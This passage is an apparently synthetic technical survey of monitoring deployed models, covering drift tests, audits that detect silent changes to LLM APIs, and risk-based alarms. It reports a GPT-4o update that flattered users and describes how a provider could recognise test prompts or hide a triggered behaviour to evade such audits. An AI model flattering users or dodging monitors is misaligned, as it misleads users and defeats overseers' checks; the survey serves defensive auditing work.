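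The contrast is less favourable to input monitoring than it appears, because the joint tests received the correct labels along with the inputs, and those labels are missing in deployment. Using the model's own predictions instead would not solve this. If the model is unchanged and always gives the same answer to the same input, the distribution of input-prediction pairs stays the same for as long as the input distribution does, so the joint test would have no change to detect, however wrong the predictions had become.

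In a full-scale trial, Pullu and colleagues took a table of 137.5 million rows from Trendyol's recommendation system and added an artificial label whose rule changed partway through. They divided the rows into 50 consecutive blocks and compared each with a fixed reference. Exact MMD compares every pair of rows, which is too slow for this much data, so they used an approximation whose running time grows in proportion to the number of rows. When the change altered between 5% and 10% of all labels, this test flagged 80.4% of the blocks with drift and 3.2% of those without. When the change altered fewer than 0.6% of labels, the test flagged none of the blocks with drift.

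The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on each column flagged every block, whether or not it contained drift, because two columns of identification numbers differed between the reference and the later blocks for reasons unrelated to the artificial change. These columns produced a gap of about 0.20, compared with only about 0.06 in the label column. Exact MMD, a joint test, also failed when run on small subsamples, raising an alarm on 98.4% of the blocks without drift. The team ran each scenario only once and set the threshold of the successful test partly on the same drift-free blocks that it used to measure false alarms.

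Rabanser and colleagues had found separate tests about as good as joint ones, and the two results are compatible. Separate tests can detect noise and rotation because these change the distribution of individual pixels, but they can't detect the changes in the artificial streams, which keep each input feature's distribution fixed. A team that doesn't know which kind of change to expect has reason to run both kinds of test, provided that it first removes columns such as identification numbers and checks each test's false alarm rate on data from a stable period.

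## The case for comparing the model's behaviour with its own past

Input monitors track only what customers write, so they can miss a change in the model. This is a risk for a retailer that rents its language model from a vendor, because the vendor can replace the model overnight while customers keep sending the same kinds of message. An embedding monitor will then detect no drift, even if the new model sends half the refund requests to the wrong queue.

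Researchers who start from this worry hold the inputs fixed instead. They send the same prompts to the model at regular intervals and test whether its answers still follow the same distribution. For each prompt $x$ in the fixed set and every possible answer $y$, the hypothesis of no change is

$$P_{\text{then}}(y\mid x)=P_{\text{now}}(y\mid x).$$

The test compares the distribution of a model's answers to a fixed set of prompts with the distribution of its earlier answers to the same prompts. Checking for identical answers would not work, because a language model normally draws each token (a word or a piece of one) at random according to a list of probabilities and can answer the same prompt in two ways within a minute. Since the prompts stay the same, a change in the distribution cannot come from customers asking different things. The test also needs no labels and no access to private messages.

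The checks a team runs before launch measure the model as it was then. If the retailer found in March that the sorter chose the right queue for 94% of messages, that figure may no longer hold once the vendor changes the model, whether the new model is better or worse. An alarm from a test that compares the model's behaviour with its own past is therefore a reason to measure the accuracy again.

### Changes that users did not hear about

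Early on 14 May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in answers to unrelated questions. xAI blamed a change to the system prompt, the instructions that an operator places before every user's message (Engadget, *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*). xAI had given a similar explanation for an incident in February, according to The Decoder (2025). Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, count three such incidents that year.

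Grok's users could see that something was wrong. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examines whether outsiders could detect less obvious changes. It covers the public documents of nine model developers and their APIs, the interfaces through which other companies' software sends requests to a model. Seven developers publish quantitative safety results, but none gives outsiders a way to check that the model answering their requests is the one the developer evaluated.

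DeepSeek kept the name "deepseek-chat" through ten documented releases over nineteen months, so software that used that name received a succession of different models. All nine developers also offer dated or otherwise versioned names, but only two publish a central list of the version behind each general name. Six have terms of service that restrict benchmarking or are broad enough to discourage it, which could also hinder the monitoring described here. One person scored the documents, and a co-author then checked the evidence. The study measures disclosure, so it doesn't estimate how often models change in secret.

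Routine checks can miss a regression. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, that made the model flatter users, fuel their anger and urge impulsive actions. The update had done well in OpenAI's offline evaluations and in a trial with a small number of users. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but none of the pre-launch evaluations measured sycophancy. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April 2025, without announcing it prominently, and began to withdraw it three days later.

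Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes faults in the systems that run its Claude models. From 5 August 2025, a routing error sent about 0.8% of requests for the Sonnet 4 model to servers set up for a different purpose. A routine change on 29 August increased that share, which peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August. Anthropic's evaluations did not detect the decline users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. The company concluded that it had relied too heavily on noisy evaluations.

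A comparison with past behaviour would have helped with only some of this. OpenAI's engineers knew they had changed the model, so a test that detected a difference would have given them no new information. They needed to know whether the difference was harmful. Developers who build on such a model, however, may not know that it has changed.

Anthropic's engineers did not know about the misrouted requests, and a small test could easily have missed them. If each request had a 0.8% chance of going to the wrong server, a check of ten requests had only an 8% chance of including a misrouted one. If each request had a 16% chance of being misrouted, the check's chance rose to 83%. These figures assume that each request was routed independently, but Anthropic's system tended to send a user's follow-up requests to the same server.

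### Model equality testing

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) treats the comparison as a two-sample test. An auditor collects answers to the same prompts from the service and from a reference, which can be the same service at an earlier date or, if the model's weights are public, a copy that the auditor runs. The auditor then computes the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) between the two sets of answers.

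The researchers measure similarity with a very simple kernel. Write $z=(x,y)$ for a prompt and its answer, and $y_i$ for the $i$-th token of the answer. Then

$$k(z,z')=\mathbb 1[x=x']\sum_{i=1}^{L}\mathbb 1[y_i=y'_i],$$

where $L$ is the maximum length. Answers to different prompts have similarity zero, and answers to the same prompt score one point for each position at which their tokens agree. If every word is one token, "your parcel will arrive tomorrow" and "your parcel should arrive tomorrow" score four out of five. "Tomorrow your parcel will arrive" scores zero against the original, although it means the same.

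Ignoring meaning matters less here than when monitoring customers' messages, because any systematic change in the answers is evidence that the model or its settings have changed. A measure that matched only identical answers could in principle detect every difference, but a small sample of long answers may contain no duplicates. A measure that recorded only whether each answer passed an automatic check would detect changes in accuracy but miss most others.

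Gao and colleagues tested the method with 25 prompts, each asking the model to continue a fragment of a Wikipedia article, and limited answers to 50 tokens. They compared five models with altered versions of themselves. Some versions were quantised, storing the model's weights with fewer digits to save memory, and others added a watermark, a statistical pattern in the choice of words. With ten answers per prompt and a false alarm rate of 5%, the test had a median power, or recall, of 77.4%. It was much worse at detecting the mildest change, from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers.

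The test could also detect fine-tuning, which is further training on new examples. After 42 training steps on computer code, it detected the change more than half the time, even though its prompts had nothing to do with code. This suggests that a change made for one purpose often affects unrelated answers too.

In summer 2024 the researchers applied the test to 31 endpoints whose providers claimed to serve Meta's Llama models. An endpoint is one model as offered by one provider. Each audit cost less than a dollar. Eleven endpoints gave answers that differed detectably from those of the weights Meta had released. Some of the differences were larger than substituting an entirely different model would have produced.

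The same test works for actions. *AgentProv* (2026) applies it to language models that choose among software tools, and counts two choices as similar only if both the prompt template and the chosen tool match. MMD then reduces to the squared distance between the old and new lists of tool shares. If, for one template, a model used to choose a search tool 70% of the time and a calculator 30%, and now chooses each half the time, the squared distance is $0.2^2+0.2^2=0.08$.

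### Ranking answers against a local copy

Gao and colleagues' test sends each prompt many times, and a dishonest provider could recognise the repetition and answer those requests with the genuine model. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, use prompts from real conversations and send each one to the provider only once. They generate 100 answers to each prompt with a local copy of the model and score every answer. The score is the average logarithm of each token's rank in the local model's list of likely next tokens.

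If the provider serves the same model, its answer is equally likely to fall anywhere among the 100 local scores. Over $n$ prompts, the resulting percentiles should therefore be spread evenly between 0 and 1. The Cramér–von Mises statistic $W$ measures how far the percentiles, sorted as $u_1\le\dots\le u_n$, are from even spacing:

$$W=\sum_{k=1}^{n}\left(u_k-\frac{k-0.5}{n}\right)^2+\frac{1}{12n}.$$

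Zhu and colleagues simulated providers that answer some requests with an altered model, varied the share of those requests from none to all, and averaged each test's statistical power over that range. Against three models quantised to 4 bits, the ranking test scored 0.39, 0.64 and 0.59, while MMD scored 0.21, 0.63 and 0.50 on the same number of requests. Against hidden system prompts that switch off a model's safety behaviour, the ranking test scored between 0.86 and 0.90. On two of the three 8-bit models it scored 0.049, about the same as a test with a 5% false alarm rate that cannot detect the alteration.

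This test compares the service with a local copy of the original model, not with the service's own past. It can expose a provider that served an altered model from the first day, which a comparison with the past would miss. But it requires the model's weights, so it can't be used on closed models such as GPT or Claude. An auditor who shares the provider's random seed can go further and compare answers token by token. *DiFR* (2025) contrasts this approach with both of these distributional tests.

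### Tracking the probabilities behind one token

Chauvin and colleagues avoid long answers by using log-probabilities. Before a model draws a token, it calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and some APIs return the logarithms of the 5 to 20 highest probabilities. These contain much more information than the drawn token alone. If a probability falls from 0.60 to 0.54, an auditor can see both values directly from the log-probabilities, but would need many answers to notice the change from tokens alone.

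The log-probabilities also fluctuate when the model has not changed. Providers process many requests together, and the composition of a batch slightly alters the arithmetic. Different requests may also run on different chips. Chauvin and colleagues therefore treat each log-probability as a random measurement and compare averages.

Their prompt is the single letter "x", and they ask for one token of output. They repeat the request $N$ times in each of two periods. If a token is missing from one of the returned lists, they give it the lowest log-probability on that list, since its true value cannot be higher. For each token $i$ they calculate the average log-probability in the first period, $\bar a_i^{(1)}$, and in the second, $\bar a_i^{(2)}$. The test statistic is the mean absolute difference over all $n$ tokens:

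$$S=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|\bar a_i^{(1)}-\bar a_i^{(2)}\right|.$$

Suppose the lists contain three tokens, whose averages were −0.50, −1.60 and −2.90 in March and are −0.62, −1.45 and −2.99 now. The differences are 0.12, 0.15 and 0.09, so $S$ is 0.12. To judge whether this is large, the auditor runs a permutation test. With ten requests in each period there are 184,756 possible splits, and only two keep the old and new requests apart. All the others mix old with new. If the values hardly fluctuate within each period, these mixed splits give a smaller $S$, so the p-value is about 0.00001.

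To measure sensitivity, the researchers built a benchmark called TinyChange. They took five open models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters and made 58 altered versions of each by fine-tuning it for 1 to 512 steps, removing some of its weights, or adding random noise to the weights. Each test compared ten responses per prompt from the original with ten from an altered version. AUC here is the probability that such a comparison gives a larger statistic than a comparison of the original with itself.

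| Method | AUC (95% interval) | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking | 0.915 (0.864–0.958) | $0.14 |
| 100 multiple-choice algebra questions | 0.878 (0.802–0.944) | $332 |
| Model equality testing | 0.670 (0.612–0.731) | $146 |

The costs assume GPT-4.1 prices and one request per prompt each hour. At that rate, ten new responses take ten hours to collect, so keeping costs this low delays detection somewhat.

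The evidence that log-probability tracking is cheap is stronger than the evidence that it is more accurate. Its accuracy interval overlaps widely with that of the algebra questions, but it is more than 2,000 times cheaper. It is clearly more accurate than model equality testing on these alterations. Its advantage was largest when the researchers removed weights. It could reliably detect the loss of one weight in 1,024, while model equality testing could do so only when half the weights were lost. Model equality testing did much better in Gao and colleagues' own experiments, but this is compatible with the TinyChange results because their alterations were larger than many of those in TinyChange. Every method performed poorly on LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that makes much smaller changes to the weights. The same researchers designed log-probability tracking and the benchmark, and they tested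 no large models.

They also monitored 189 commercial endpoints from ten providers, sending the letter "x" every hour for more than four months. They compared each day of responses with the day before and reported a change only if $S$ exceeded 1.0 and was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. All but three were in models with public weights, and none were on the 19 OpenAI endpoints.

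It is uncertain whether the 37 alarms were correct. Two providers replied that they could not share details, and two others did not reply. The thresholds make it unlikely that the alarms arose by chance, but they also make the monitoring much less sensitive than in the benchmark. An $S$ of 1.0 means that token probabilities changed by a factor of about 2.7 on average, so the live results provide little evidence about whether the method can detect a single step of fine-tuning in practice.

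### Prompts on which two answers are tied

OpenRouter gives access to many providers, but only 23% of the 710 endpoints that answered a request through it returned log-probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) offers a method for services that return only text. The method relies on temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model draws its tokens. At temperature zero, the model should always choose the most probable token.

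For most prompts, a slight change in the model leaves the most probable token the same, and the output at temperature zero does not change. The exceptions are border inputs, prompts on which two or more tokens are tied for first place. Let $g$ be the gap between the raw scores of the two leading tokens. If no other token matters, the leading one has probability

$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-g/\tau}}$$

at temperature $\tau$. Suppose that a small change to the model moves the gap from 0 to 0.05. At temperature 1, the probability rises from 50% to 51.2%, and an auditor would need thousands of answers to notice. At temperature 0.01, it rises from 50% to 99.3%. Where two answers used to alternate, one of them has almost vanished. On a prompt where the gap moves from 3 to 3.05, the model gives the same answer before and after.

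The researchers prove a general version of this result. For two tokens, their measure of how easily an ideal test can detect a small change reduces to

$$\mathrm{SNR}^2=\frac{\delta^2\,p(1-p)}{\tau^2},$$

where $\delta$ is the rate at which the change moves the gap. On a border input, $p(1-p)$ stays at 1/4 while $\tau^2$ shrinks, so the ratio grows without limit as the temperature approaches zero. On any other prompt, $p(1-p)$ shrinks faster than $\tau^2$, and the ratio falls to zero.

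Rounding and fluctuations between requests make ties common enough to find by trial, although exact ties should almost never occur in theory. The B3IT method sends many very short prompts three times each at temperature zero and keeps those that produce more than one answer as border inputs. It then collects 50 reference answers to each of five border inputs. A later check takes three new answers to each and computes the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between each answer's old and new shares. If two answers used to be equally common and only one remains, the distance is 0.5.

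On an extended version of TinyChange with nine models, B3IT reached an AUC of 0.9 at $2.20 a year. The best competing text-only method reached 0.61 at the same price and 0.88 only at $67 a year. B3IT's price is not directly comparable with the $0.14 for log-probability tracking, because B3IT makes 15 requests an hour instead of one.

The team found border inputs on up to 78% of 131 commercial endpoints. It could not test two others because the model reasons before it answers and the provider hides that reasoning, which contains the first token. In a separate trial, the team checked 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. Good outside evidence supports one of them, since the provider Together AI had announced that it was redirecting requests for one Mistral model to a newer one. The trial counted a change only if the distance stayed below 0.5 for at least four days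 and then above it for at least four, so it would have missed a change as short-lived as OpenAI's sycophantic update.

### Accumulating evidence over time

A monitor that runs a new test every hour will eventually raise a false alarm, and a strict threshold will make it miss small changes. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) deals with both problems by adding up evidence from successive tests. Its system, Stability Monitor, also uses a semantic baseline, but builds it from the model's answers to fixed prompts instead of from customers' messages.

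Each fingerprint takes 800 short requests. The system converts the answers into embeddings and compares them, prompt by prompt, with the embeddings in a baseline fingerprint. It uses the energy distance,

$$E=2\,\mathbb E\lVert X-Y\rVert-\mathbb E\lVert X-X'\rVert-\mathbb E\lVert Y-Y'\rVert,$$

where $X$ and $X'$ are embeddings of baseline answers and $Y$ and $Y'$ are embeddings of new ones. This is close to MMD, with distances in place of similarities. The system sums $E$ over the prompts and obtains a p-value from a permutation test.

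It then combines the p-values over time using e-values. An e-value is a non-negative score that averages at most 1 when nothing has changed, so it reaches 20 by chance no more than one time in twenty. Under suitable conditions, a running score built from e-values keeps this guarantee no matter how often the monitor checks it. When the accumulated evidence passes a threshold, the system reports a change and adopts the latest fingerprint as its new baseline.

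In controlled tests, the researchers replaced a model with one from another family, a newer version or a quantised copy, or changed its serving software. The system reported each of these changes at the next hourly fingerprint. When they lowered the temperature from 0.7 to 0.6, the system had to accumulate evidence over 18 fingerprints, or 14,400 requests, to detect the change. It raised no false alarms, but each test included too few fingerprints before the change to establish a false alarm rate.

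Results from live services were mixed. In November 2025, Moonshot's own endpoint for Kimi K2 was completely stable, while nearly every fingerprint of the model at the provider DeepInfra triggered an alarm. It is hard to say what a return to normal would look like for a service that varies this much. In December, the provider Parasail confirmed one alarm and explained that a failed machine had forced it to switch hardware suppliers.

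Shorter probes make each check cheaper. Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, ask a model to pick from a small set of options, such as numbers or colours. Models have different favourites, so the shares of each answer can identify them. The researchers compare the shares with those from a trusted endpoint, using a chi-square test for each of five probes, and combine the five p-values as

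$$T=\frac15\sum_{j=1}^{5}\tan\!\left[\pi\left(\tfrac12-p_j\right)\right],\qquad p=\frac12-\frac{\arctan T}{\pi}.$$

This formula gives most weight to the smallest p-values. If four probes give 0.5 and one gives 0.001, the combined p-value is 0.005, so one revealing probe is enough to detect a substitution. In tests on 16 models, the method distinguished the claimed model from its substitute in all 240 pairs. Even for the hardest pair, the average p-value was about 0.005. Each audit used 250 requests and cost between $0.003 and $0.048 for the four models in the cost analysis.

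### Harmless differences and untested inputs

A sensitive test of equality detects many differences that users would not care about. On one endpoint in the log-probability study, the text of the tokens changed while their probabilities stayed the same, probably because of a superficial change in how the software splits text into tokens. When Zhu and colleagues applied MMD to a Mistral model served by Hugging Face, it detected a difference in every trial. The provider was leaving out a space at the start of each answer, and the detection rate fell to 21% once the researchers put it back.

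Settings can have the same effect. Miao and colleagues found that, for some models, minor configuration changes were enough to make their test report a difference even though the model was the same. The test cannot identify the cause. Chauvin and colleagues argue that providers should disclose any systematic change, because such changes can prevent researchers from reproducing results. That is a reasonable demand, but it does not help the retailer decide whether to stop using the sorter. For that, the retailer has to measure errors, and the researchers recommend following an alarm with a fuller evaluation.

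A lack of alerts is also hard to interpret, because the test covers only the prompts in its fixed set. Gao and colleagues' result for fine-tuning on code is somewhat reassuring about changes to the weights, but many changes happen in the software around the model. According to Abraham and Bucknall, Microsoft's Azure service applies a content filter by default that OpenAI's own API does not. Adding such a filter would probably not change the answer to "x".

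Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes of this kind from spring 2026 to Claude Code, a programming tool built on the Claude models. Anthropic lowered the tool's default reasoning effort, introduced a bug that repeatedly deleted the model's earlier reasoning, and added an instruction to keep answers short. The API was unaffected, so a monitor sending fixed prompts to it would have found nothing. A monitor sending the prompts through Claude Code would still have missed the bug unless it left sessions idle for more than an hour. The instruction to keep answers short passed several weeks of internal testing, but a broader set of evaluations later showed a 3% drop on one measure.

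Hostile changes are even harder to detect, because a provider that recognises the test prompts can send them to the original model, and someone who plants a hidden behaviour can tie it to a phrase that none of the test prompts contain. Abraham and Bucknall warn that if regulators require tests with a fixed set of prompts, providers may optimise for those prompts while behaviour drifts on others. They suggest rotating the prompts or keeping some of them secret, but concede that this would only reduce the problem.

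The retailer can improve the test's coverage by using real customer messages as prompts, which Gao and colleagues' software allows. With 25 messages from March, the test would check the kind of work the sorter does. But if none of the 25 mentions a medicine and the vendor starts blocking messages about medicines, the test will not detect the change.

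## The case for raising an alarm only when errors rise

After an alarm about customers' messages or a vendor's model, the retailer must still find out whether the sorter now makes more mistakes. In *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2022) propose monitoring the mistakes directly. They argue that data shift constantly in practice, that a shift can leave a model's accuracy almost unchanged, and that needless alarms make a model more expensive to run. They do not estimate what share of real shifts is harmless.

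In one of their simulated examples, points fall into two well-separated classes. The share of one class drops from 70% to 30%, but a model that tells the classes apart stays about as accurate as before. Something similar happens to the retailer when a courier strike doubles the share of delivery complaints. If the sorter handles delivery complaints well, an input monitor will raise an alarm even though customers get the same service as in March.

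Podkopaev and Ramdas therefore want a monitor to ignore harmless shifts, and its false alarm rate should not rise however often someone checks it. They measure harm by the model's risk, or expected loss, $R=\mathbb E[\ell(f(X),Y)]$. If the loss $\ell$ is 1 for a wrong queue and 0 for a right one, the risk is the error rate. The retailer could give some mistakes a higher loss than others, as long as the loss has an upper limit.

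An error monitor works regardless of what caused the drift. It can even detect concept drift, such as that caused by the retailer's decision to move refunds for late parcels to the delivery team, because staff who check the sorter's answers will mark more of them as wrong.

### Bounds that hold at every check

The method needs correct labels for some of the live messages. Let $Z_i$ be the loss on the $i$-th labelled message and $\mu_i$ its expected value. The running risk is the average expected loss since monitoring began:

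$$\bar R_t=\frac1t\sum_{i=1}^{t}\mu_i.$$

The monitor then works as follows:

1. Measure the error rate on a labelled reference sample and add a margin. The result, $U$, is an upper bound that lies below the true reference risk with probability at most $\delta_S$.
2. Choose a tolerance $\varepsilon$, which is the rise in risk that the retailer will accept.
3. After each new labelled message or batch, calculate a lower bound $L_t$ on the running risk. The probability that this bound is *ever* too high, at any $t$, must be at most $\delta_T$.
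4. Raise an alarm as soon as $L_t>U+\varepsilon$.

If the running risk never exceeds the reference risk by more than $\varepsilon$, the monitor can raise an alarm only if one of the two bounds fails. The probability of a false alarm over the monitor's lifetime is therefore at most $\delta_S+\delta_T$. This holds for any kind of drift, provided the losses are bounded and the observations are independent. The labelled messages must also be representative of the rest. For example, a retailer that learned of errors only from complaints would overestimate the risk.

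Step 3 rules out an ordinary confidence bound, which is valid only for a single check. When Podkopaev and Ramdas recalculated an ordinary 90% bound as simulated data came in, it had soon been wrong at least once in more than 10% of the streams. Dividing the allowed 10% chance of error among the checks makes the bounds much wider than necessary, because successive checks share most of their data.

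A bound that holds at all times comes from a running score like the one that Stability Monitor builds from e-values. Here the score is the fortune of an imaginary gambler who bets that errors are more common than they really are. It starts at 1, and after $t$ messages it has become

$$W_t=\exp\!\Big(\lambda\sum_{i=1}^{t}(Z_i-\mu_i)-\psi(\lambda)V_t\Big),\qquad \psi(\lambda)=-\ln(1-\lambda)-\lambda.$$

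Here $\lambda$, a number between 0 and 1 fixed in advance, sets the size of the bets, and $V_t$ adds up the squared differences between each loss and the average of the losses before it. The game is never favourable to the gambler, so by a result called Ville's inequality the probability that $W_t$ ever reaches $1/\delta_T$ is at most $\delta_T$. Rearranging this gives the lower bound:

$$L_t=\frac1t\sum_{i=1}^{t}Z_i-\frac{\ln(1/\delta_T)+\psi(\lambda)V_t}{\lambda t}.$$

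*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) uses this simple version to estimate detection delays. For drifting data, Podkopaev and Ramdas average over many values of $\lambda$, so the gap between the bound and the observed error rate shrinks towards zero as data accumulate.

### The method applied to the retailer

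Suppose staff checked all 5,000 reference messages from March and found 300 errors, or 6%. Let $\delta_S=\delta_T=0.025$, for a total false alarm probability of 5%. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result for bounded losses, gives a margin of $\sqrt{\ln(40)/10{,}000}\approx 0.0192$, so $U$ is 7.92%. With a tolerance of 5 percentage points, the monitor raises an alarm when the lower bound exceeds 12.92%.

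Now suppose that the error rate is 20% from the first day of monitoring. With $\lambda=0.3$, $\psi(\lambda)$ is 0.0567, and $V_t$ grows by about 0.16 per message. If exactly a fifth of the labelled messages are errors, the bound develops like this:

| Labelled messages | Errors | Lower bound $L_t$ | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20 | 4.68% | no |
| 200 | 40 | 10.83% | no |
| 300 | 60 | 12.88% | no |
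| 400 | 80 | 13.90% | yes |

The alarm comes after about 300 labelled messages. A plain rule that compares the observed error rate with 11% might have let the retailer react within days, but it would also raise many alarms by chance, especially early on, when there are few messages.

The delay is much longer if the sorter works well at first. If the error rate is 6% over the first 1,000 labelled messages and then jumps to 20%, the running risk takes about 560 more messages to rise above 11%, and the alarm takes about 2,300 more to trigger, both counted from the jump, because the average still includes the earlier messages.

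Podkopaev and Ramdas describe a remedy that starts a new test at every observation and raises an alarm when any test does. The guarantee is now that, on average, at least $1/\delta$ observations pass before a false alarm. With $\delta=0.05$ that is only 20 messages. To guarantee an average of at least 10,000, the retailer needs $\delta=0.0001$, and the alarm then comes about 1,170 messages after the jump, however long the good period lasted. *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (2025) also builds its monitor on betting. Zhang and colleagues class it among the methods that test the risk at each moment rather than the average risk since the start.

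### Which shifts turned out to be harmful

Podkopaev and Ramdas tried the method on a network trained on clean handwritten digits, with a tolerance of 10 percentage points. They fed the network digits that had been blurred, overlaid with a zigzag, or moved within the frame. Only moving the digits consistently triggered the alarm, although it is arguably the mildest of the three changes to a human eye. The result was the same when they trained five networks instead of one.

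In another experiment, a model gave each colour photograph a set of possible labels meant to contain the right one about 90% of the time. The researchers added fog at three strengths and treated a drop of 5 percentage points in that rate as harmful. Only the thickest fog consistently triggered an alarm. These experiments support the claim that visible shifts can be harmless, but the corruptions were artificial and the monitor received the correct label for every image.

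The researchers also tested conformal test martingales, which look for any sign that the data no longer come from a single distribution. They gave this method the correct labels and a score that reflects the model's mistakes, but it still responded much the same to slow harmless drift as to slow harmful drift. It also missed a harmful shift that was present from the first observation, because nothing changed after that. Labels are therefore not enough, and the monitor must also compare the errors with a fixed standard.

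### Estimated errors in place of true ones

A bank that must wait a year to learn which borrowers default cannot measure its model's errors in time to use this monitor. *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues, 2024) replaces the missing errors with estimates. A second model, trained on labelled reference data, predicts how large the first model's error will be on a given input. This can be easier than the original task, because the second model only has to recognise the kinds of input on which the first makes large errors.

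The second model's estimates are usually poor, so the researchers use them only to flag inputs with a high estimated error, rather than averaging them. They use labelled reference data to choose the cut-offs for "high" true and estimated error that catch as many high-error inputs as possible while keeping false flags below 20% of all flags. After launch, they track the share of inputs flagged, minus both the share of false flags in the reference data and margins for chance.

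Suppose that in March the second model flags 4.5% of the retailer's messages. Real errors account for 4 percentage points and false flags for 0.5. This month it flags 14%. If false flags are no more common than in March, at least 13.5% of messages are now errors, before allowing for margins of error.

The guarantee against false alarms depends on that "if". The share of inputs that the second model flags although the first handles them well must not rise above its reference level. In the researchers' own experiments this held in only about half the cases, although the excess in the others was often below one percentage point. The guarantee also says nothing about missed changes. Concept drift that leaves the messages unchanged also leaves the flags unchanged, so the monitor remains silent while errors rise. (A later section gives a proof that unlabelled data cannot settle the matter in general.)

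The main experiment used four data sets, on house prices, bicycle hire, credit and health. The researchers removed most or all of one group from the data, such as houses above the median for some feature, trained models on the rest, and then gradually brought the group back. This produced more than 7,000 shifts. The flagging method detected 83% of the harmful shifts, and 11% of its alarms were false. Averaging the estimated errors instead detected 67%, and 41% of the alarms were false. The methods achieved these results even though the second models explained at most about a quarter of the variation in the errors.

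The comparison is less clear than it looks, because the researchers graded each method against a version of itself that used true errors. That standard counted 2,971 harmful shifts for the flagging method but only 1,218 for the averaging method. When harmful shifts are more common, a smaller share of alarms will be false even if the method is no better.

The reported results also come from a more sensitive variant of the test, which compares the 13.5% with only the 4% of March messages that were both flagged and wrong. This variant could raise an alarm because the second model has become better at finding errors, even if errors have not become more common. The original variant, which compares the 13.5% with all the errors in March, detected none of the shifts in the house-price data.

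A test on US census data came closer to natural drift. For each state, the researchers trained a model on 2014 data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000, then applied it to the other states and Puerto Rico over five years. The flagging method detected 48% of the harmful shifts, while averaging the estimates detected 1%. With the flagging method, 1.9% of alarms were false, and the alarm came on average about 430 observations after the shift. The researchers counted any rise in error as harmful, so some of the missed shifts may have been too small to matter.

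### Disagreement among models that fit the reference

Many models can fit the same reference data about equally well. They tend to agree on inputs like those in that data and to disagree on unfamiliar ones, where the data did not determine the answer. Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, use such disagreement as a warning sign in a method called D3M.

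D3M gives the monitored network a last layer that produces a probability distribution over its outputs instead of a single set. Drawing from this distribution yields $K$ alternative sets of answers to the same $m$ inputs. If the $k$-th alternative set differs from the model's normal answers on $d_k$ of the inputs, the statistic is the largest rate of disagreement:

$$\phi=\max_{k\le K}\frac{d_k}{m}.$$

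The researchers calculate $\phi$ for 1,000 batches drawn from held-out reference data, using 5,000 alternatives for each. After launch, they calculate it for a batch of live inputs and raise an alarm if it is higher than in, say, 90% of the reference batches. For example, if no more than 8 of 50 messages differed in 90% of the March batches and 13 differ today, the monitor raises an alarm. After launch, the monitor needs neither labels nor the original training data, which matters for hospitals that cannot keep patients' records on every device.

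The theory assumes that the correct answer to a given input has not changed and that the true rule is one of the models under consideration. Under these assumptions, if the deployed model's error rises, its disagreement with at least one well-fitting model must also rise, because the true rule is itself a well-fitting model.

A monitor needs the converse to ignore harmless shifts, but the proof does not establish it. Nguyen and colleagues derive it by assuming that disagreement rises by at least $2(\kappa+\epsilon)$, where $\kappa$ bounds the total variation distance between old and new inputs and $\epsilon$ is the error allowed on the reference. But no probability can change by more than the total variation distance, so disagreement can rise by at most $\kappa$, and the assumption can never hold once the inputs have changed. The method's guarantee against false alarms covers shifts that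 leave disagreement unchanged, which are not the same as shifts that leave the error unchanged.

Amoukou and colleagues describe how a monitor that tracks disagreement between models can raise a false alarm. In their example, a perfect classifier receives inputs from a new region and still gets all of them right, but other models that fit the old data equally well give different answers there. They also tested Detectron, an earlier disagreement method, on the health data. Given 3,500 live observations, it detected 98% of the harmful shifts, but 60% of its alarms were false. Their own method detected 67% of the shifts, and 2% of its alarms were false.

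The main experiment with D3M used three data sets on which models are known to do worse after the shift: heart patients from other hospitals, a newly collected version of the CIFAR-10 photographs, and tissue slides from another hospital. The table gives the share of 50-input batches on which each method raised an alarm.

| Method | Heart patients | New photographs | Tissue slides |
|---|---|---|---|
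| D3M | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.99 |
| Detectron | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.96 |
| Classifier test | 0.98 | 0.04 | 0.59 |
| MMD with a learned kernel | 0.27 | 0.05 | 0.69 |

Disagreement worked far better than comparing distributions on the new photographs, which look very similar to the old ones but are harder for the model. The ordinary classifier test did best on the heart patients, where D3M's detection rate varied greatly between runs, with a standard deviation of 0.33.

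These three data sets contain no harmless shifts, so the researchers tested for false alarms on records of more than 200,000 hospital patients. A model trained on earlier years to predict death within 14 days remained about as accurate in later years, and D3M raised few alarms. When they trained a model on patients aged 18 to 52 and tested it on groups with a growing share of patients over 85, accuracy fell and every method raised an alarm.

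D3M's detection rates are probably optimistic, because the researchers chose the method's settings partly by how well it detected the harmful shift. An engineer cannot do that for a shift that has not happened yet. The researchers also repeated each experiment until they had ten runs with a false alarm rate below 10% on reference data, and left out the rest, but an engineer could do the same before launch.

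### A few true labels and many synthetic ones

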